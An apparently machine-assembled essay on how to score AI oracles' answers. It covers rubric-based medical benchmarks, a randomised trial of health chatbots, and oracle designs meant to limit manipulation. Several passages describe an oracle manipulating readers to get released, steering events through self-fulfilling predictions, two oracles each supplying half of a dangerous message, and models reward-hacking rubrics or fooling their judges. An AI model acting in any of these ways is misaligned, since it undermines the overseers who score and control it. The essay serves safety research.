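To score one answer rather than a whole series, an evaluator has to choose a comparison. Van Rooy gives two. The first compares the asker's best action after the answer with what the old plan would bring, given what the asker now knows. The second compares the asker's prospects after the answer with their prospects before it. For a perfect forecast, in thousands of pounds, they give:

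| Answer | Gain over the old plan | Change in prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Wet (40% of the time) | 0 | +90 |
| Dry (60% of the time) | +50 | −10 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

The averages are the same, but the measures reward different answers. The first measure gives an oracle no credit for confirming a plan, even if the confirmation reassures the farmer, while the second gives the most credit for good news. A developer who trained an oracle to improve the asker's prospects, as the asker sees them, would be training it to predict rain regardless of the evidence.

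Informativeness and value can also coincide. Van Rooy builds on a proof by José Bernardo (1979) about a weather forecaster who decides only which probabilities to announce. If the forecaster's pay follows the logarithmic score, the expected value of asking a question equals the expected reduction in entropy, up to a constant. Informativeness is the right measure of value for someone who only wants accurate beliefs, but it can mislead when the asker has something else to decide.

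The asker's decision also affects how complete an answer has to be. A driver low on petrol needs to know about one open station, while someone drawing a map of petrol stations needs all of them. Van Rooy (2003) argues that whether a reply fully answers a question depends on the decision behind it, and Benz argues in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers* that a partial answer can be as appropriate as an exhaustive one. A benchmark such as *HeurekaBench*, which gives top marks only to answers that include every fact in the reference answer, suits the mapmaker better than the driver.

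### The question asked and the question meant

People don't always ask the question whose answer would help them most. In *Beyond Questions & Answers*, Ozzie Gooen (2021) distinguishes the question somebody asks from the "enlightened" question, the one they would have asked with more information and insight. He also distinguishes the ideal answer, which best addresses the question, from the ideal response, which most benefits the asker.

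In his example, someone asks for the best way to get to a dentist appointment that day. An answer to that question names a road and a time to leave. An answer to the enlightened question is that the dentist is ill, so the appointment won't take place. The most helpful response might have nothing to do with the dentist, and the oracle might instead warn of a likely power cut and suggest borrowing a generator.

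Scoring the answers against the question asked would put the route first and the generator last, while scoring them by benefit to the asker might reverse the order. The route is useless if the appointment is cancelled, so giving an oracle full marks for it seems perverse.

But the asker often has information that the oracle lacks. She may know that the dentist is ill and be going to collect a prescription. For this reason, Gooen thinks that a good answer is the best response an answerer can attempt in almost all cases at present. Free responses would also be much harder to score. An evaluator can judge a route by comparing it with other routes, but would have to compare the advice about the generator with everything else the oracle could have mentioned.

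An oracle that chooses its own topics also has more influence over what people think about and do. Gooen expects that a very powerful oracle would not stay an oracle for long, because people would stop asking questions and would instead rely on it to tell them whatever they needed to know. That may be convenient, but it removes much of the restriction that made oracles seem like a cautious design.

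A reasonable compromise is to require a direct answer and reward additional information only when it tells the asker that the question is based on a mistake or no longer matters. The oracle would then give the route and mention the dentist's illness, but get no credit for the generator. The evaluator could check an addition by asking people afterwards whether they would have withdrawn their question if they had known it. However, oracles that get credit for additions will tend to make more of them.

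### Rubrics for long answers

Medical benchmarks show how well people can score long answers in practice. HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, and a judge, usually a language model, decides which criteria a response meets. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. It also reports that models' scores fell by about a third when they were based on the models' worst responses instead of their average ones.

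The standard method adds up the points, so a response can make up for missing something important by including many small things. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. A rubric gives 5 points for sending the parent to hospital and 1 point for each of eight minor tips, such as offering fluids. A response that only sends the parent to hospital gets 5 of the 13 points, and one that only gives the tips gets 8.

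*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect of training a model on such sums. Training raised the HealthBench score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which the training didn't use and which assess whether the response makes the right decision for the user. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt, one of which was that the response should not bury the referral in text.

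The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see what the rubrics rewarded. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Removing the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording alone changed it.

Length was not the main cause, since cutting the answers by 42% did not change the second score. That score rose to 36.8, with no loss on the first, when the criteria were put into a few groups and a response earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, though that model's answers were cautious and met few of the detailed criteria. A language model did all the scoring, so these figures reflect its judgment of how far the responses met the physicians' criteria.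 The damage also depended on the subject. In writing tasks, two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time.

Rubrics may also give too little weight to truth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria and found that most of the reward was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. A model can meet many of these criteria without being right. During training, the share of these inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or the response to avoid something.

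Open questions add another difficulty, because the right response may be that nobody can tell. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests AI-written rubrics on questions that the evidence can't settle. In one example, a response that gave a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest one. This is a single case, but Kalai and colleagues found that right-or-wrong marking has the same fault of rewarding a confident answer over admitting uncertainty. Here the fault comes from the person or model that wrote the rubric.

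Better rubrics take a lot of expert time. For *HealthBench Professional*, a successor based on clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT, at least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each example over three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on this benchmark, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. The comparison scores written responses and doesn't measure what clinicians or patients did after reading them.

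### Votes from users

The easiest way to involve the person asking is to ask which of two answers they prefer, or whether they liked the one they got. Developers can collect millions of these votes on questions people actually ask.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said afterwards that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A user's vote on an answer records how useful it seems just after reading. The farmer who has heard "wet" is happier than the farmer who has heard "dry", though neither knows yet whether the forecast is right. Readers also find it hard to notice false claims in a persuasive answer, so votes can't replace fact-checking.

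Votes are better evidence about things the reader can judge immediately, such as whether an answer was clear or addressed the right question. They would also be more informative if developers collected them later. The owner of the leaking building can't rate a diagnosis well on the day she receives it, but she can a month after the repair, once she has watched the pressure gauge.

Much of the research on health chatbots has a similar weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found ten on assessing symptoms and managing minor illness, which relied mainly on what people reported thinking or doing. Studies of whether people would follow a chatbot's advice mostly asked about their intentions instead of observing their behavior.

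### Exams for the reader

An evaluator can test what readers have learned from an answer instead of asking what they think of it. *True understanding comes from passing exams* proposes a way to do this with two AI systems and a person.

Both systems start with the same probabilities. The evaluator prepares a huge list of yes/no questions, each close to 50-50 given those probabilities, and includes the opposite of every question. The first system receives new evidence and explains it to the person. The evaluator then draws one question at random. The second system, which has not seen the evidence, puts the question into plain words, and the person answers it. Both systems earn a reward if the person is right.

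The list is too long for the person to memorise, so the first system has to explain something general. Because the list includes opposites, someone told to answer "no" every time will be right only half the time. The second system can't hint at the answer because it doesn't have it. The exams can also be rare, as long as nobody knows when one is coming. If 1% of 10,000 conversations end in an exam, people who learned nothing should get between 40 and 60 of the 100 questions right, so a much better result is evidence of understanding.

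The owner of the building with two leaks might have to say whether the pressure will hold if the plumber replaces only the cellar valve. An owner who understands the diagnosis will answer no, because the pipe on the third floor would still be cracked. One who remembers only that the valve leaks will wrongly answer yes.

A commenter on the post objected that most differences between the old and new probabilities may not matter to people, so someone could understand the important news and still fail the exam, or pass without knowing that news. The post's author accepted this and suggested a third system that would look for questions people get wrong without help. Another commenter argued that the first system might find a compressed list that people can memorise without understanding.

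The proposal also needs an answer key. If the key comes from the first system's conclusions from the evidence, the exam measures how well the person has learned those conclusions, whether or not they are true. For example, every reader could pass after learning a mistaken theory of a disease from the oracle.

### A trial of medical advice

A randomised trial measures usefulness most directly, because it compares people who received answers with similar people who did not. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,298 adults in the UK, led from the University of Oxford.

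Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, using a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might be relevant. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

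The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

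The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model names a relevant condition in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People who used the models did far worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was about as good at choosing the level of care and clearly better at naming conditions. It had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

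Without a control group, the assistants would have looked useful, because participants who used them chose the right level of care more often than the 20% expected from guessing. But the control group, which didn't use the assistants, chose the right level of care about as often and was better at identifying conditions. With 600 responses per group, though, the trial could have missed a gain or loss of about five percentage points in the choice of care.

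### Where the answers got lost

Some of the loss happened because the models did not receive the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out symptoms that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

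More information was lost after the model replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but at most about half of those mentions could have ended up in people's final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

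Tests without human users didn't predict these failures. The models did well on 236 related questions from medical licensing exams, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

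Satisfaction was also a poor guide. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had not made better decisions. A developer who relied on those recommendations would have wrongly concluded that the assistant worked.

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take more care over the advice. The models also date from 2024, but more medical knowledge alone could not have helped much with naming conditions, since the models already did so about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. To do better, a newer model would have to get more information out of people or make its main point easier to find. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with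 real users.

### Other users and other trials

Users with medical training may get more out of the same kind of system. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 34 students diagnosed cases with a language model and 34 without one. The students with the model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, the two steps at which the Oxford participants failed.

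Medical training doesn't guarantee that users benefit, however. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. A trial result therefore applies to the combination of system and users tested, and a developer can't learn whether an oracle helps patients by testing it on doctors.

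A system can remedy incomplete descriptions by asking follow-up questions. To test this, *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app in the United States to five versions of a symptom checker. Clinicians compared the system's lists of possible diagnoses with lists from other clinicians. This design can show whether questions help a system reach the right diagnosis, but not whether users then believe it or act on it.

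Trials need large samples when the expected benefit is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 48% in correct decisions, researchers would need about 1,550 responses in each group, more than twice as many as in the Oxford trial. Trials also need many people who face similar decisions, so there is no control group when a government asks an oracle once whether to build a tidal barrage.

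A trial can measure usefulness even if nobody knows the right answer, as long as there are enough similar decisions. The Oxford researchers used doctors' judgments as an answer key, but a trial of real patients could count how many recovered. Suppose an oracle explains a crop disease that no scientist understands and recommends a treatment. Researchers could send the advice to 200 farms chosen at random from 400 and compare their harvests with those of the other 200. If the farms that received the advice did much better, the advice was useful to them, though the oracle's explanation of the disease could still be wrong.

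## What scoring demands of an oracle's design

A developer could use the harvests from the crop-disease trial to train the oracle as well as test it, by rewarding advice that leads to larger harvests. The scoring method would then influence which answers the oracle learns to give. It would also limit which questions people could ask, because a developer can't reward an answer that nobody can score.

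### When an answer changes the outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose engineers will repair a bridge if an oracle gives it at least a 50% chance of collapsing this year. The chance of a collapse is 70% without repairs and 1% with them. If a developer scores the oracle on what happens after the engineers read its report, the expected Brier scores (lower is better) are:

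| Report | Do the engineers repair the bridge? | Chance of collapse | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 70% | 0.69 |
| 50% | Yes | 1% | 0.25 |
| 70% | Yes | 1% | 0.49 |

No report scores better than a report of 50%, even though that isn't the chance of collapse either with or without repairs. The engineers need to hear 70%, but that report's score is almost twice as bad because it leads them to make repairs that prevent the collapse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want predictions that stop themselves from coming true.

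Other predictions are self-fulfilling. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. An answer of 10% would make the chance of success 10%, and an answer of 90% would make it 90%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives the oracle no reason to prefer the answer that helps her. An answer of 80% would also be self-fulfilling but would score worse, at 0.16, because the result would be harder to predict.

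*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, assumes a worst case in which the oracle would get its highest possible reward by escaping its makers' control, and at least one of its possible answers would lead somebody to release it. An oracle that maximises its reward would give that answer to any question.

### The counterfactual oracle

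If people always switched the oracle off and never read its answers, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by hiding only a few answers, chosen at random. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers with a number *o*.
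2. There is then a small chance, say 1%, of an erasure event, *E*.
3. If no erasure happens, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If an erasure happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with *o* and rewards the oracle accordingly.

The reward is

*R* = *I*ₑ · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ₑ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. An answer that people read earns nothing, even if it persuades them to release the oracle. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of *F* in that case, written 𝔼(*F* | *E*). It has to answer before it knows whether an erasure will happen, so people read the same answer that the automatic system would have scored.

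For the bridge, the best report is now 70%, because nobody would repair the bridge after an erasure. In the other 99% of cases, the engineers read this report and make the repairs. The report correctly describes what would happen if nobody read it, which is what the engineers need to know.

A drawback of this design is that some warnings never reach the engineers. If the oracle gave this warning about 200 bridges, a 1% chance of erasure would hide about two of the warnings, and the engineers would have to leave those bridges alone. The oracle also learns slowly because it gets feedback only from erasures. At the same 1% rate, it would have to answer about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. People then never lose an answer, but the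 quality of the answers depends on how well the model describes a world where nobody reads them.

### What the automatic judge has to settle

A counterfactual oracle can answer a question only if the automatic system could score the answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people would test the treatment after an erasure and pass the result to the system. If they wouldn't, the oracle has no incentive to give a good answer, even when people read it.

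This makes expensive questions affordable. If a trial costs £10 million and the chance of erasure is 1%, the expected cost is £100,000 per question. But somebody must be ready to pay the full £10 million whenever an erasure happens, and to wait for the result. The episode can't end until the result arrives, so the design is of little use for training an oracle on questions about 2060.

After an erasure, people also have to behave as the question assumes. They might be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle can foresee this, its best answer will predict what happens after people read the second oracle's answer, so the prediction will not be free of an oracle's influence.

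The automatic judge must also be hard to fool, because it still reads the oracle's answers after an erasure and the safety argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate it. A program that copies a profit figure from a company's accounts gives the oracle little to manipulate, but a language model that grades an essay is much easier to fool and may accept false claims, as the judges of long answers do.

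Within these limits, the oracle can answer several questions at once, with a reward equal to the sum of their scores. It can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. To score that kind of answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a rule whose expected score rises with the probability of the outcome named. This prevents the oracle from choosing a very unlikely outcome and correctly giving it a low probability.

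### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the oracle's prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became

0.7 × (profit without a prediction) + 0.6 × (prediction).

The oracle was a small neural network that predicted a company's profit from its name. It learned only from cases in which its prediction was erased instead of published. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because publishing a prediction changed the profit.

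Take a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction. The oracle learns to say 6, but once people read this, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Replacing the prediction with 7.8 doesn't fix the error:

| Published prediction | Resulting profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

A prediction *q* is self-confirming if *q* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*q*, which gives *q* = 10.5. After perfect training, the oracle's prediction for this company is 1.8 below the actual outcome once people read it. Across all 26 companies, the rule implies a mean squared error of about 19 for published predictions.

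Whether 6 is a good answer depends on why someone asks. A regulator who wants to know how the company would do without the publicity needs the answer 6, while an investor who will buy shares after publication needs 7.8. In this experiment, the investor could correct the oracle's predictions by comparing past ones with the profits that followed, which were always 1.3 times as high. But the investor would have to keep the corrected figure private, since publishing it would change the profit again.

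Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" for someone who has read it. But there may be no self-confirming answer, as in the bridge example, or several, as in the founder example, which has three. Heitzig argues that choosing among them is itself an act, which a capable system could use to steer events.

The proposed remedy is to report a range and fix the rule for calculating it in advance. In simple cases, one end of the range is the outcome if the oracle declines to answer, and the other is the self-confirming value that people would reach by repeatedly updating the prediction. For this company, the range is 6 to 10.5. If readers act on any figure in this range, the profit also falls within it. The oracle can no longer choose its answer to its own advantage, but the investor gets a less informative answer.

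A range is also harder to score because, as Heitzig notes, proper scoring rules work well for single probabilities but are hard to extend to sets of them. The calculation requires an estimate of how people would react to each possible announcement, but evaluators can observe only the reaction to the one the oracle makes.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. If people can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, the list can include any shorter message.

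The reward comes from what happens after people read the answer. Suppose the oracle has to name the company whose shares will do best over the next week. With |*L*| companies on the list, and *r* as the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week, the reward could be

(|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1).

With 11 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best, 0.5 for the sixth and 0 for the last.

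But the announcement could make people buy the named company's shares. Suppose that without it, company A's shares would rise by 10% over the week, B's by 8% and C's by 3%. If being named adds one percentage point to a company's rise, only A would finish first when named. If it adds five points, B would rise by 13% when named and beat A, so the oracle could get full marks for naming either company. If it adds eight, C would also finish first when named, so the oracle's choice would determine the winner.

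Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would be best when the oracle gives none is still best when it gives one. The oracle's answer may change the outcome, as long as it doesn't change which answer is best. The one-point case passes this test and the others fail. To apply the test, people need some idea of how strongly they will react to the answer.

People also have to settle each reward before they ask the next question. Otherwise, the oracle could give answers that are harmful only in combination. The same danger arises if people divide a long answer between two oracles. Suppose a leak could be in any of 1,024 flats, and people think answers of up to 5 bits are safe. They can ask one oracle which of 32 blocks has the leak (5 bits), shut off that block's water to check, and then ask another oracle which of the block's 32 flats has it (5 more bits).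 But if the answer is a code that works only when complete, nobody can check the first half alone, and the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

### Comparing the advice with a random choice

Many useful questions have no outcome that a program can look up. Suppose a foundation asks an oracle which of 100 research projects to fund. If the foundation funds the recommended project and it does well, the oracle may have chosen wisely, or any of the 100 might have done well with the same money. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project, chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better the recommended one does.

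The judges compare the oracle's project with the random one, so the oracle gets no credit for the effect of the money itself. Nobody has to know which of the 100 projects was the best. The judges can use a subjective standard, since they only have to say how much better one project did than the other. Their judgments will be fairer if they don't know which project the oracle chose, though Armstrong and O'Rourke don't require this.

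One comparison is weak evidence, because an oracle that picks at random will win half the time. The foundation would need nearly 50 pairs of projects to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a random oracle from one whose picks win 70% of the time. It would also spend half of its money on projects that nobody recommended.

*Contest*, the 2019 post that announced a competition for good oracle questions, adapts this idea for the counterfactual oracle. People commit to fund two randomly chosen teams for a year if an erasure happens, and the oracle picks the team that would most consistently beat the others. In the post's example, there are a million projects to choose from. If the oracle gets a score only when its chosen team is one of the two, and the chance of an erasure is 1%, it would get a score about once in 50 million questions. That may be enough for an oracle that already reasons perfectly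 about its expected reward, but not for one that has to learn from experience.

### What the contest showed about checking

The competition offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be safe and useful. Entrants had to say how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome by its end. Six days before the deadline, Stuart_Armstrong (2019) reminded them in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* that every question also needed "some automated way of checking the Oracle's answer". He added that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how the designs worked.

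One entry for the low-bandwidth oracle shows how hard it can be to check an oracle's answer. People would give the oracle a set of writings on how to make powerful AI safe, and it would choose the paragraph that most deserved further study. Researchers would then work on that paragraph for a fixed period, perhaps three months, and rate their progress against a baseline. Their rating would be the oracle's reward.

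The entry acknowledges that this rewards apparent insight rather than actual insight. A paragraph that leads the team to an elegant but mistaken theory could score higher than one that exposes a dull but serious error. The comparison with a random project has the same problem, because random selection makes the comparison fair but doesn't correct judges who are impressed by the wrong things. The judges could wait five years to see which ideas survived, but that would delay the oracle's reward by just as long.

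The prize for the counterfactual oracle went to proposals that used it to predict human work. In one, the oracle predicts the most popular posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over a future period if nobody saw its answer. After an erasure, a program compares the prediction with the posts people wrote. If there is no erasure, researchers can read the predicted posts at once instead of waiting for someone to write them.

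This turns an open question into one about what certain people would conclude, which can be checked later. A research group could ask what its own report would say after a year's work. With a 1% chance of erasure, the group would have to do that work for only about one question in 100 and could read a prediction of the report for the other 99. But as with the expert panel, the oracle learns to predict what people would conclude rather than what is true, so if the group would reach a wrong conclusion, that conclusion is the best-scoring answer.

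An answer might also score well by exploiting flaws in the comparison program instead of resembling the posts. Another commenter on the contest worried that a different AI system might write some of the posts to manipulate their readers. The oracle would then pass on the manipulation by predicting those posts accurately.

### What Scientist AI estimates

All these designs assume that an oracle will pursue its reward, and then limit what it can gain by manipulating people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid creating that motive at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they compare an AI system that learns from rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is strong enough to take the fish, it has no reason to do the tricks. Their alternative, Scientist AI, estimates probabilities without being trained to bring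 about any outcome. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its principle as separating an understanding of the world from preferences about it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in detail. Its central component, the Predictor, learns to estimate a statement's posterior probability, which is how probable the statement is given a fixed collection of data and a set of starting assumptions. Training must not favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what its answers would cause in the world. Developers also can't use results observed after release to choose between saved versions, though they can add those results to the data for a later Predictor, but only as ordinary records.

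To keep the Predictor from simply repeating what people say, the developers first have to label the data. A measurement, a completed computation or a proven theorem counts as a fact. Most other text counts only as evidence that somebody said something. For example, a flat-earth website's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards goes into the data as "the website stated this in 2025". During training, a second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations for each such record, and these must include the possibility that the claim is true.

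Suppose a bridge's main cable has a 10% chance of being corroded. An inspector would report corrosion 80% of the time if it were there and 10% of the time if it weren't. If the inspector does report it, the chance that the cable is corroded rises to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 47%.

The owner would call the cable sound in the brochure 95% of the time whether or not it was corroded, so the brochure adds no evidence. A system that imitates people might repeat the owner's claim. The Predictor should give a 95% chance that the brochure contains the claim, but only a 53% chance that the cable is sound.

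This difference resembles the one between the human simulator and the direct translator in Eliciting Latent Knowledge. Bengio and colleagues argue that training will favour the factual explanation because one fact can explain both measurements and many people's statements. They present this as an assumption for researchers to test, and say they have only partly solved the wider problem. The Predictor may still contain information it can't put into words.

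### Testing probabilities for claims that nobody can observe

No measurement can show directly whether a person intended to deceive someone. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the posterior probability of that intention is below 30%" is a mathematical claim, so given the data and the starting assumptions, it is true or false even if the intention remains hidden. If evaluators knew that the Predictor was never more than 5 percentage points from the posterior, they could infer from an output of 47% that the posterior was between 42% and 52%.

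Anyone can calculate the exact posterior for the cable and compare it with the Predictor's output, but evaluators can't measure error this way on a dataset large enough to be useful, because the exact calculation is infeasible. Even an exact posterior could be wrong about the world. If the inspector had confused two bridges and nothing in the data suggested it, 47% would still be the correct posterior, but it would be a poor guide to the cable.

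Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests that don't require knowing the true answer. Evaluators can reword or translate a statement and see whether its probability changes. They can check whether contradictory statements both get high probabilities, and whether a statement ever gets a higher probability than something it implies. They can also compare pairs such as "the drug saves lives" and "the manufacturer says the drug saves lives". If the manufacturer says this about every drug it sells, the Predictor should give the second statement a much higher probability.

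These are consistency checks, so the Predictor could pass them all and still be wrong. The last test is the most informative, because it can expose a system that reports what people say instead of what is true. Evaluators could strengthen this test with claims that most people once believed and researchers have since disproved. They would have to leave the disproof out of the training data, or the Predictor could get the right answer by repeating the experts.

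The central promise in Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* is that people can trust the system when it expresses high confidence, though it may withhold some of what it knows. The 2026 paper makes a version of this precise. For example, it counts an answer as overconfident if the Predictor assigns a claim a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, and it proves that such answers become rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's outputs get close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. An output within 5 percentage points of the posterior can't be overconfident in this sense, so the hard part is meeting that assumption. The paper leaves efficient ways of approximating the posterior, and tests of the labelling process, to future work.

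### What critics say about Scientist AI

One criticism is that a prediction made as if nobody will read it will be less accurate, since people ask for predictions in order to act on them. According to Heitzig, *The Scientist AI* still recommended such counterfactual questions. In Bengio and colleagues' later paper, the Predictor instead estimates what would happen if the system released a particular answer. A separate program then looks for an answer that would remain correct after its release, which for the fictional company is 10.5. If there are several, it chooses between them by an explicit, audited rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. This answers the criticism about accuracy, but the outcome now depends partly on whoever writes the rule.

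*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would develop the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method has practical and theoretical faults. It also doubts that a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can predict its own effects without having a stake in them, because nothing in training rewards it for those effects. They also argue that harmful predictors are very rare among those training could produce, since lasting harm would take many coordinated errors. But they say random testing could disprove this claim, not establish it.

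In an interview with Bengio, Wiblin reports two more practical objections, that the approach might be less sound in practice than in theory and that it might arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that developers could build it in stages, at no greater cost than current systems. Neither side can settle this without a working system to test.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes the 2026 paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. LawZero expects to use the system for research and as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' harmful actions. A guardrail is hard to score because when it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm. Evaluators would see some of the harm it failed to prevent but could rarely tell when it had blocked a harmless action.

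Scientist AI can also give a probability only to a statement that is true or false. It could estimate how lowering the voting age to sixteen would affect turnout, or how many people support the change. If there is no fact about whether sixteen-year-olds should have the vote, it has nothing to estimate. The other designs exclude different questions:

| Design | What needs a score | Who or what gives the score | When | Questions it excludes |
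|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Erased answers, compared with a measured outcome | An automatic system | After the outcome, following an erasure | Those that no measurement will settle, and those about what happens once people read the answer |
| Counterfactual oracle that predicts human work | The match between erased answers and what people produce | An automatic comparison | After people finish the work, following an erasure | Those that the people concerned couldn't answer correctly themselves |
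| Low-bandwidth oracle | The result of the chosen answer | An automatic system or people | Before the next question | Those without a short list of safe answers, and those where naming an answer makes it the best one |
| Recommended project against a random one | The difference between the two projects' results | People | At a date fixed in advance | Decisions that allow only one choice, and those whose results appear too late or mislead the judges |
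| Scientist AI | The fit between its probabilities and a fixed collection of data | The training program, with consistency checks by evaluators | During training and before release | Those with no true-or-false answer |
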